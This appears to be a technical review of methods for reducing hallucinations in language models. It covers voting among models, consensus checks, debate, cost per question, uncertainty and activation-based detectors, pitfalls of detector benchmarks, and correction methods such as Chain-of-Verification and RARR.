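Voting among models works better when they are of similar quality. Till and colleagues tested 15 open models with 6 to 141 billion parameters on 11 sets of questions covering reasoning, general knowledge and common misconceptions. They selected 586 teams whose members were fairly strong and had similar scores on separate questions. They then compared each team with its own members, giving the single model as many samples as the whole team.

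| Ensemble | Compared with a typical member | Compared with the best member |
|---|---|---|
| Well-matched teams of open models | 3.7% higher accuracy | 1.3% higher accuracy |
| 15 unequal models on Colombian law | About 10 points higher | 6 points lower |
| Groups of three from 15 unequal models, hard questions | Not reported | 10 points lower on average |
| The same groups, easier questions | Not reported | 2 points lower on average |
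| Three models of similar accuracy | Not reported | 2.7 points higher than three samples of the best model |

The last three rows come from Chen, who tried all 455 groups of three from a pool ranging from Claude Opus 4.8 to small, cheap models. For the matched comparison, Chen used six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Their error correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples of the best model. The gain was positive in all 60 ways of dividing the data, but it ranged from 1 to 5 points. On mathematics, it was smaller and not statistically significant.

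These results are fairly consistent. Repeated samples of one model share most of their errors, so replacing some samples with answers from an equally good model helps a little, while using answers from a worse model usually hurts. Whether a paper reports success then depends on its baseline. Comparing a vote with the typical model in the group is fair if nobody knows which model is best for the task. A developer who can grade a hundred test questions can usually find out, and should compare the vote with the best model.

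Till and colleagues found that stronger teams gained more reliably, which is surprising because accurate models share more errors. They suggest that a strong model also repeats its own mistakes more consistently, so it gains less from repeated sampling and more from a second model. The strongest models in their teams were still well below the current leaders, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for stronger models.

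A program can also give better models more weight. For independent voters choosing between two answers, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that a voter is right:

weight = ln((1 − p) / p)

A model that is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is wrong 30% of the time gets 0.85. Two of the weaker models have a combined weight of 1.69, which is too little to outvote the better one, but three have 2.54, which is enough. Weights also partly address a problem that Till and colleagues acknowledge, in which several models that make the same error outvote the one model that is reliable on a niche topic. But the weights would then have to differ by topic, and estimating them would take many more graded questions.

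In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) learned such weights from data. Fifteen models estimated the probability that statements from a forecasting site would come true. A program set the weights using 160 older statements, then used them to combine the models' estimates for 94 newer ones, all settled after the models' training data ended. The weighted forecasts were more accurate than those of any single model and than simple averages or medians. A neural network did about as well as a plain weighted sum, so the benefit came from the weights rather than a complicated rule.

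This is consistent with the co-failure ceiling. Forecasts of 60% and 80% can average to 70%, which neither model gave and which may be closer to the truth. Averaging recalled values of 24.8 and 28.0 is not useful when one of them is wrong. The result is therefore better evidence for combining estimates than for combining recalled facts.

### When every answer agrees

A consensus rule reduces errors mainly by giving fewer answers. In an early test, *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 78 multiple-choice questions with answers, in the style of India's civil service exam. Experts judged 57 of them (73.1%) correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B then answered each question separately, and the system approved an item only if all three agreed.

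| | Correct items | Faulty items | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 57 | 21 | 73.1% |
| Approved by all three models | 43 | 2 | 95.6% |
| Rejected | 14 | 19 | 42.4% |

The system caught 19 of the 21 faulty items but also discarded a quarter of the good ones. The 95.6% figure depends on just two errors, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 85.2% to 98.8%, though even the lower end is a large improvement over 73.1%. Two models did almost as well as three, reaching 93.9%. One of the checkers had also written the questions, so its vote was hardly independent.

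Agreement between samples of one model is weaker evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course each drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 answers. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases (interval 40% to 56%).

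GPT-4.1 was right in 48% of all cases, so the published figures imply that it was right about 52% of the time when its samples agreed strongly and about a third of the time when they did not. Strong agreement was therefore almost worthless as proof that an answer was right, although disagreement was a useful warning sign. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached 80% agreement less often on the same questions, and when it did, it was wrong 36% of the time.

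The number of possible answers also matters. For GPT-4.1-mini, agreement predicted correctness better on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA, which has four options per question. With so few options, samples can easily agree because of a bias in the model. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for certain positions in the list. It is harder to attribute agreement to such a bias when 40 of 50 samples give the same unusual three-digit number.

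The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the GPQA comparison on 48 questions, using a fixed prompt and recording the versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than the smaller model's did, but were no more accurate. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the 48% figure should not be applied to current ones. But the small difference between one and four attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra on easy questions suggests that strong current models also repeat their mistakes.

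Naik and Ding reached different results partly because they studied different kinds of agreement. Three different models can expose an error that one model would repeat 50 times. The questions also differed in difficulty, since 73% of Naik's items were correct from the start. Different models can still agree on false claims. In the true-or-false tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

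### Whether debate is better than voting

Unlike voting, debate could in principle let a minority answer win. If one of three models is right and can show why, the others may change their answers. This is most likely when a right answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a model that answers that there are two Ds in DEEPSEEK can correct its answer by checking another model's letter-by-letter count. But if one model recalls a figure as 24.8 and two recall it as 28.0, they can't check which is right without a document that gives the figure.

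Debate also makes the members' errors less independent. After reading the others' answers, a model may adopt a confident false claim that it would not have produced alone. If all three then agree, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than agreement between models that had not communicated.

The evidence that debate works better than plain voting is weak. Till and colleagues report that self-consistency and later work based on it improved on both debate and self-reflection, in which a model criticises its own answer. However, they say this in a one-sentence summary of earlier research, and their own experiments did not include debate. A fair test would also let both methods generate the same number of answers. Three models that answer and then revise twice produce nine answers, so they should be compared with a vote among nine answers rather than three.

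The co-failure ceiling applies to a debate if the final answer must be one that a model gave at the start. It doesn't apply in the same way if the models can reach a new answer, for example by combining one model's correct first step with another's correct second step. Until someone shows that debate produces such gains with the same amount of compute as voting, voting is the better default for short factual questions.

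### Cost per question

An ensemble always costs more than a single answer from the same model. The table uses invented prices of 2 cents per answer for a strong model and 0.1 cents for a cheap one.

| Method | Answers per question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the strong model | 1 | 2 cents |
| Self-consistency, strong model | 5 | 10 cents |
| Self-consistency at the budget Till and colleagues used | 40 | 80 cents |
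| Vote of one strong and two cheap models | 3 | 2.2 cents |
| Debate among three strong models, with two revisions | 9 | More than 18 cents, because later prompts include the earlier answers |
| Five cheap answers, then the strong model for a quarter of questions | 5.25 on average | 1 cent |

Adding two cheap models to a vote with a strong one costs little more, but the cheap models may outvote the strong one. Till and colleagues found that a mixed group of models can be cheaper and more accurate than 40 samples from its strongest model, but the group is still expensive compared with a single answer from that model.

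The system in the last row is a cascade, which sends a question to a more expensive model when cheap answers to it disagree. Chen tested a cascade that started with GPT-5-nano, which scored 74.8% with five samples per question, and passed some questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 92.1%. On questions not used to set it up, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than randomly dividing questions between the two models for the same money. In Ding's tests, a cascade was worse than always using GPT-4.1-mini. The larger GPT-4.1 was no more accurate on those questions, so passing it the difficult ones did not help.

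A developer can also calculate how many extra answers it takes to prevent one error. In the ideal case of three independent voters, two extra answers per question prevent 9.6 errors per 100 questions, or about one error for every 21 extra answers. On Google DeepMind's easy questions, even a perfect choice among four attempts would take about 20 extra answers to prevent one error by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and roughly 3,000 to prevent one by GPT-6.2 Astra.

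## Detecting hallucinations in a finished answer

A system that has sampled several answers can return the most frequent one and also treat disagreement among them as a warning that this answer may be wrong. Some detectors measure the model's uncertainty this way. Others examine the model's activations or compare the answer with outside sources.

| Detector | Access to the model | Extra cost | Errors it tends to miss |
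|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities of the tokens | Almost none | Errors that the model makes with confidence |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One short request | Errors that the model makes with confidence |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, in its simplest form | About ten more answers, and comparisons between them | Errors that the model repeats in every sample |
| Activation classifier | The model's internal activations | Very little per answer, but thousands of labelled examples for training | Errors unlike those in its training data |
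| Claim-by-claim checking | Text only | From three to more than 100 searches per answer | Errors that the sources share, and claims that no source covers |

### Why most flags can be wrong

The developer sets a threshold, and the detector flags every claim that scores above it. Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false.

If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a detector that flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones will flag 40 false claims and 95 true ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags are correct, because there are 19 times as many true claims as false ones.

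| False claims per 1,000 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The same detector therefore becomes less useful as the model it monitors improves. It will also look better on a benchmark full of hallucinations than in ordinary use. With 50 false claims, raising recall from 80% to 100% would increase precision only to 34%, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% of true claims would increase it to 68%.

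Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen false claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how common errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision when errors are rare.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

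The cheapest warning sign is a spread of probability over several tokens. Entropy measures this spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the candidate tokens, and *p* is the probability of each. If a model gives the heating value of coal coke as 24.8 with a probability of 50%, 28.0 with 40% and 25.1 with 10%, the entropy is 0.94. With probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, it is 0.22.

Entropy also rises when the model has several ways of wording the same fact, so it can be high when the fact itself is not in doubt. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) tested several detectors on short questions about trivia, general knowledge and biomedicine, including perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own tokens low probability. Across the four sets of questions, perplexity's AUROC was 0.53 to 0.62 for Qwen3-14B, which is little better than guessing, and 0.59 to 0.76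 for the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

Asking a model how confident it is requires no access to its probabilities. A related method, P(True), shows the model its answer along with several alternatives, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of "true". In Yao and colleagues' tests, a similar self-assessment by Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.79, which was better than perplexity. However, a model that has learned a falsehood may also rate it as true.

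### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy separates doubt about the fact from doubt about the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Another model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
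3. A program adds up the probability of each group and computes −Σ p ln p over the groups instead of over tokens.

The full version weights each answer by its token probabilities. A simpler version just counts the answers in each group, so it works with any chatbot, and it performed about as well.

Suppose that a model answers the coke question five times. Four answers give 24.8 in different words, and one gives 28.0. The groups have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is:

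−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. The result would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if they gave five different figures. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 1.61 every time, even when all five answers meant the same thing. The score applies to the question as a whole, so it is 0.50 whether the user sees 24.8 or 28.0.

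Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, with sentence-length answers and no documents. Averaged over the 30 combinations, its AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over whole answers, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier that used the model's activations. Unlike semantic entropy, the classifier needed labelled examples, and it became less accurate when its training questions came from a different dataset.

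Two biographies of the same person may differ only because they cover different events, so Farquhar and colleagues split long answers into individual claims before checking them. They took 150 claims from 21 biographies by GPT-4. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again did better than asking the model whether the claim was true, but it now required several answers for every claim.

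The grouping can also cause false alarms. When some answers gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the program put them in different groups and reported uncertainty, although all were right. Pesaranghader and Li warn that too high a temperature makes the answers too random and inflates the entropy, while too low a temperature hides real disagreement.

### Falsehoods that the model repeats

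If the model answers 28.0 all five times, the semantic entropy is zero and the detector does not flag the answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, not errors the model has learned. Learned errors can be common, as with the graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4.1's samples strongly agreed and were wrong almost half the time.

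Kim and colleagues measured this weakness with seven uncertainty-based detectors. They separated errors that some rewording of the question would correct from errors that persisted under every wording. The detectors missed 36% of the correctable errors and 34% of the persistent ones. Persistence alone made little difference to detection, probably because a model can give a different wrong answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday.

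The difference appeared when the researchers also allowed the model to say "I don't know" and excluded every persistent error on which it then expressed doubt. Only about 4% of the original failures remained as persistent errors, and the detectors missed an average of half of them. Results varied widely between detectors, but on average they did worst on the errors the model kept making without expressing doubt. Detectors that used the model's activations were the exception and caught persistent errors more often than correctable ones.

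### Classifiers that read the model's activations

The simplest activation classifiers, or probes, compute

suspicion = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations for a token at one layer, *w* and *b* are numbers that the classifier learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes *h* to generate the token, so the check adds almost no time.

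Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used such classifiers to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. They prompted models for long answers full of specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. One classifier left the writing model unchanged. Another used LoRA, which adds small trainable adjustments to the model's layers. These adjustments improve detection but can also change what the model writes.

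| AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B | Long answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple classifier | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Classifier with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The classifiers detected hallucinations in long answers much better than every uncertainty measure did. Semantic entropy was no better than token entropy here, unlike in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, possibly because names and dates can be worded in fewer ways than whole sentences, so grouping answers by meaning corrects less.

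The classifier with LoRA caught 72% of the invented details in long answers, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. If 5% of the details in a text were invented, just over a quarter of its flags would be right. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable to use in products.

The classifier also relies on the wrong kind of clue when every name is real but the relation between them is false, as when a sentence places a real chemist at a real university where she never worked. The AUROC is also imprecise, because it measures agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 details. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged details as false.

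A classifier attached to one model can check text from another, which partly removes the need for access to the model that wrote it. In these tests, doing so usually lowered the classifier's AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. An open model could screen the output of a closed service this way, though it would have to process all the text again. Detection was harder when the text came from a larger model, perhaps because the smaller model lacked the information needed to identify the true statements in it.

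### The loss of accuracy on new subjects

A classifier may learn what errors look like in one subject instead of what errors have in common. Yao and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on trivia and general knowledge and then trying them on biomedical questions. The older classifier, SAPLMA, reads the activations at the end of the answer. Their own method, QAOD, first removes the part of those activations that points in the same direction as the question's:

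v = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q) / |h_Q|²] × h_Q

Here h_A and h_Q are the activations at the end of the answer and of the question. If h_Q were (1, 0) and h_A were (3, 2), the result would be (0, 2). The removed part varies most with the subject, so removing it leaves the classifier less able to rely on the subject.

| AUROC on biomedical questions | SAPLMA, trained on biomedicine | SAPLMA, trained on other subjects | QAOD, trained on biomedicine | QAOD, trained on other subjects |
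|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

SAPLMA lost most of its usefulness on the new subject, while QAOD lost about two points. A second version of QAOD, which puts the question's activations back in, was the most accurate on subjects it had trained on, scoring 0.81 to 0.86 for biomedicine, but it scored only 0.65 to 0.74 when it had not trained on the subject. Both versions needed less than 2% of the computation used to generate the answer. The results are promising, but they come from tests on one new subject with a single random seed.

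Other detectors have transferred poorly. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) applied five detectors developed on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on documents, to another question set, SQuAD, and got AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. The classifiers of Obeso and colleagues did transfer to medical answers that they had not been trained on, but their training prompts covered a wide range of fields, including viral DNA replication, so medicine differed less from their training data.

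### Checking each claim against sources

Checking an answer against outside evidence can expose a falsehood no matter how often the model repeats it. Like HalluHard, FActScore (2023) splits an answer into claims and judges each one, but it takes its evidence from Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) searches Google instead. Wikipedia covers less, but results based on it vary less from one run to the next. *IUQ* (2026), which adapts both tests, therefore used only the SAFE prompts that had a matching Wikipedia article.

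Splitting an answer into checkable claims is hard. A checker can't verify "She won it again in 1911" until it fills in who she is and what she won. It also needs to leave out opinions, as VeriScore, a later checker, does. The score can mislead too, because a model can raise its share of supported claims by dropping the difficult ones, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

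Checking more claims usually takes more searches. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to group claims about the same person or event, search only when it is unsure, and reuse what it finds. They compared it with their own runs of older checkers and with models that judged claims from memory. The table shows F1, a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over supported and unsupported claims. The last column shows the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepted.

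| Checker | Searches per answer | Average F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 62% | 66% |
| FActScore | 36 | 65% | 47% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 65% | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 74% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from memory | 0 | 72% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, from memory | 0 | 54% | 90% |

Even the best of these checkers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the scores cover only claims that a program could match to the benchmark's own list, and it matched far fewer for FActScore than for EAVer. But the gap between the two models that judged from memory is still too large to ignore, since the strong one judged reasonably well and the weak one accepted almost everything.

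EAVer saves searches by having the model judge a group of claims without looking anything up when it is highly confident about the whole group. A widely believed falsehood can therefore pass, as it can in an uncertainty test, because the model is confident in it. EAVer's average score does not show this weakness. Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model does not share the error.

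### When no evidence turns up

A failed search is weak evidence that a claim is false. A reference table that gives 24.8 contradicts a claim of 28.0, but an obscure person's birthday may not be online. *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore uses three labels, as VeriScore does, to separate contradicted claims from those the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. A checker with only two labels treats both kinds of claim as unsupported.

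*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined whether numbers in papers written by AI research agents could be traced to their sources. A strict automatic checker certified only 34% of the traceable numbers. A language model given the same evidence as the human annotators recognised 97% of the traceable numbers in a held-out set, and about 89% of the numbers it accepted were traceable. Of the 52 numbers in that set that both the checker and the model accepted, 51 were traceable. Requiring both to agree is therefore a good way to certify claims but a poor way to find false ones, because most traceable numbers would fail the strict check.

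Checking is simpler when the user has supplied the source. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined 6,461 examples from six human-labelled datasets, covering tasks such as summaries, biographies and translations. Detectors had to mark the exact words that the evidence did not support. A detector trained on RAGTruth had an F1 of 0.87 on RAGTruth's question-answering task, but only 0.35 on biographies and 0.37 on open questions. GPT-5 mini, given only instructions, scored more evenly, from 0.40 to 0.60 across the six tasks. Letting it reason first raised its average from 0.43 to 0.50.

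Much of the shortfall in GPT-5 mini's F1 of 0.50 came from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. The model marked 75% of the faulty passages at least in part. Huang and Lane then had GPT-5.4 examine the passages it had missed entirely, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. If those judgments and the other labels are correct, GPT-5 mini found about 89% of the real errors. This estimate may be too high, since one model was reviewing the failures of another from the same company. Most of the remaining misses were subtle, such as a summary that turned a limited finding into a general one.

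### Whether detector benchmarks reward truth

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so a detector can score well by tracking length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested the average length of ten sampled answers alone as a detector. Length had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Eigenscore analyses activations across several answers, but its scores still correlated with length, at 0.83 and 0.89.

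The labels in many benchmarks make this worse. Researchers often counted an answer as a hallucination if it shared too few words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. A correct answer with a long explanation then counts as false. When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced these labels with those of a model judge, which agreed much better with human judgments, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral on one dataset fell from 0.85 to 0.58. (This is a 31% drop from the original score. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.) In another experiment, repeating an answer's sentences four times raised the measured AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96, although this added no information.

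Answers that the model judge marked wrong were also longer, so the link between length and error is not purely an artefact. But a detector that relies on length would probably fail once a developer asked for short answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) checked for this by comparing outputs of similar length. Its activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four length groups, compared with 0.89 to 0.97 for an outside model judge. Both did worse on the longest tenth of outputs, at 0.87 and 0.80 respectively, though that group had only 31 examples.

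The type of task can also help predict whether a text contains a hallucination. In the RAGTruth results for Llama 2 7B, 86% of the texts written from structured data contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flagged all the texts written from structured data and no others, and it had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, then a leading detector based on activations, had 0.73 to 0.75. When the three tasks were scored separately, one version of ReDeEP had only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58, so most of its apparent accuracy came from distinguishing between tasks.

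A detector that flags too much can also score well on a benchmark if most of the answers are faulty. PsiloQA, a detector trained almost entirely on examples containing hallucinations, had one of its best SHAM-Bench scores on a set of summaries of which 91% were faulty. On answers based on documents, where errors were rare, its F1 for marking the faulty words was 0.07.

The same detector's prediction can receive very different scores. If a model wrongly writes "born in 2002", one annotator may mark only the year and another the whole phrase. In an example from *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit the benchmark marks and the formula it uses. The paper also warns that if a benchmark is built by inserting errors into correct text, a detector may learn to recognise traces of the insertion instead of falsehood.

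Testing a detector on ordinary answers avoids many of these faults, but it takes a lot of work. If 5% of claims are false, someone has to check 1,000 claims to find 50 false ones. Even then, a detector that catches 40 of the 50 could have a true recall of about 67% to 89%.

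## Correcting an answer after it is written

Once a detector has flagged a claim, a system can delete it, soften it, replace it with information from a source, rewrite the whole passage, or pass the claim to a person. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, of which 50 were false, the detector flagged 40 of the false claims and 95 of the true ones. How the system handles those 135 claims determines how accurate and complete the final text is.

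### What can follow a flag

Suppose that replacement repairs 60% of the flagged false claims and spoils 5% of the flagged true ones. The number of false claims then becomes:

50 − 0.6 × 40 + 0.05 × 95 = 50 − 24 + 4.75 ≈ 31

The table compares this with the other actions. It assumes that a person needs five minutes per claim and makes no mistakes.

| Action on the 135 flagged claims | False claims left | Effect on the 95 true ones | Time |
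|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 of 865 | All lost | Almost none |
| Soften | 50 of 1,000, 40 of them with a warning | All get a needless warning | A short rewrite |
| Replace from a source | About 31 of 1,000 | About 5 become false | At least 135 searches, if each claim needs its own |
| Pass to a person | 10 of 1,000 | None lost | About 11 hours |

Deletion cuts the error rate from 5% to 1.2% and takes almost no time, but it also removes a tenth of the true claims. A long biography is usually still useful without a few details, but if the user asked only for the heating value of coal coke, deleting the figure leaves no answer.

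Softening a claim changes "28.0" to "I think about 28.0, but check this". This is no longer a hallucination under Kim and colleagues' strict definition, but the figure is still wrong. Readers also have to check 135 claims to find 40 errors, and may start to ignore the warnings. A hedge can also add a falsehood, because "Some sources give 28.0" is a new claim and those sources may not exist.

Rewriting the whole passage makes sense when one mistake affects all of it, such as when a biography describes a different person with the same name. But the new text can contain new errors, so it needs checking too.

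Human review is slow, and reviewers can make mistakes. The two students who checked claims for HalluHard sometimes disagreed. A sensible system would probably combine these actions, replacing a claim when it finds a clear source, deleting a minor claim when it finds none, and sending important claims, such as drug doses, to human reviewers.

### Chain-of-Verification

A draft with one wrong fact might read, "Steelmakers use coke in blast furnaces. Its higher heating value is 28.0 million Btu per short ton, so two tons supply 56 million Btu." The correct figures are 24.8 and 49.6 million Btu.

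Chain-of-Verification, introduced by Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, uses the same model for every step:

1. The model writes the draft.
2. It writes questions that test the draft's claims, such as "What is the higher heating value of coal coke?"
3. It answers each question in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft. Suppose it now answers 24.8.
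4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a revised version, which should give 24.8 and 49.6.

The separation in step 3 matters because the model is more likely to repeat "28.0" if the prompt already contains it. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several versions on biographies written by Llama 65B, using FActScore to measure the share of facts that Wikipedia supported.

| Version | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
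|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in the prompt | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Questions answered separately, then an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

By these figures, the last version cut unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. Lists, such as those of politicians born in a given city, lost a larger share of their correct content. The best version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also cut right names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

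The method relies on models being more accurate on short questions than in long answers. Only about 17% of the names in the model's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but gave her birthplace as Chicago when asked directly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

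But if the model has learned 28.0 as the heating value, it will probably give 28.0 again in step 3. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, for this reason, the method may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data. In the original tests, the search-based chatbot Perplexity still did better on very rare facts. The checking also takes many more calls to the model. With ten questions, the most accurate version needs 23 prompts instead of one, although many can run at the same time.

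### RARR

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, took the evidence from the web instead. Their system can edit text from any model. For the draft about coke, it would work as follows:

1. A model writes search questions that cover everything in the draft.
2. For each question, the system retrieves five web pages and keeps the most relevant passage of four sentences.
3. A model decides whether the passage and the draft imply the same answer to the question. A passage that gives 24.8 disagrees with the draft.
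4. If they disagree, a model identifies the words to change and edits only those. The system rejects very large edits.

The corrected answer comes with up to five passages as evidence. It would probably still contain an error, because the system changes "28.0" to "24.8" but may leave "56 million Btu" unchanged. Gao and colleagues' system made this kind of error when it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

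The wording of the search also affects which evidence it finds. In one example, searching for the draft's own sentence, which stated that California produces the most peaches, turned up an article supporting it. Searching for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article naming South Carolina.

The edits are deliberately small. An editor could make a text perfectly grounded by replacing it with a copy of a web page, so Gao and colleagues also measured how often the revision kept the original intent. On answers by Google's PaLM, revision raised the share of sentences that the evidence fully supported from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the revisions kept the intent. An older editor, EFEC, raised the share to 48.3% but kept the intent in only 16% of cases, often because it had reduced the passage to a single sentence.

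Most sentences still lacked full support after an eight-point gain. RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for, so an invented detail that no web page mentions usually stays in the answer. Misleading evidence can also lead it to replace a true claim with a false one. In one case, it changed a series' original channel from NBC to MeTV, which only showed repeats.

Later systems follow the same general plan. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) compares RARR with newer revisers such as FIDES. *FactCorrector* (2026) corrects long answers. In tests on four models, its corrected answers had the highest share of supported claims for two models and the second highest for the other two. Its tests also included answers that were already true, to measure how much the corrector changed them needlessly.

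### Whether a model can correct itself without evidence

The simplest form of correction is to ask a model to review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this usually made answers worse. The last column shows the results when the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Review stopped by the answer key |
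|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

Some earlier papers had reported large gains because they used the answer key in this way. The key prevents the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, the mistake it makes without the key. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop in mathematics amounts to 13 answers, but accuracy fell for all four models on both tests.

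Other gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. One task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. When Huang and colleagues added this instruction, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. They also compared debate with a simple vote, using nine GPT-3.5 answers for each method. Debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%.

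A second attempt may also raise the score only by putting the same answer into a form that the scoring program can read. When *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated this effect from real changes in content, most of the large apparent gains disappeared.

The main argument for self-correction is that checking can be easier than answering. The short questions in Chain-of-Verification support this, as does an experiment in *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) that put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. A model that corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 may leave the same mistake alone in its own text. For 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was 64.5% lower on average when the error was in their own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so these models had the ability to correct it but weren't using it.

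*Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposes reviewing an answer in a fresh session, where the model receives it as outside text. This probably helps less than one would expect from the 64.5% figure, because Tsui planted the errors in that test. When he took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

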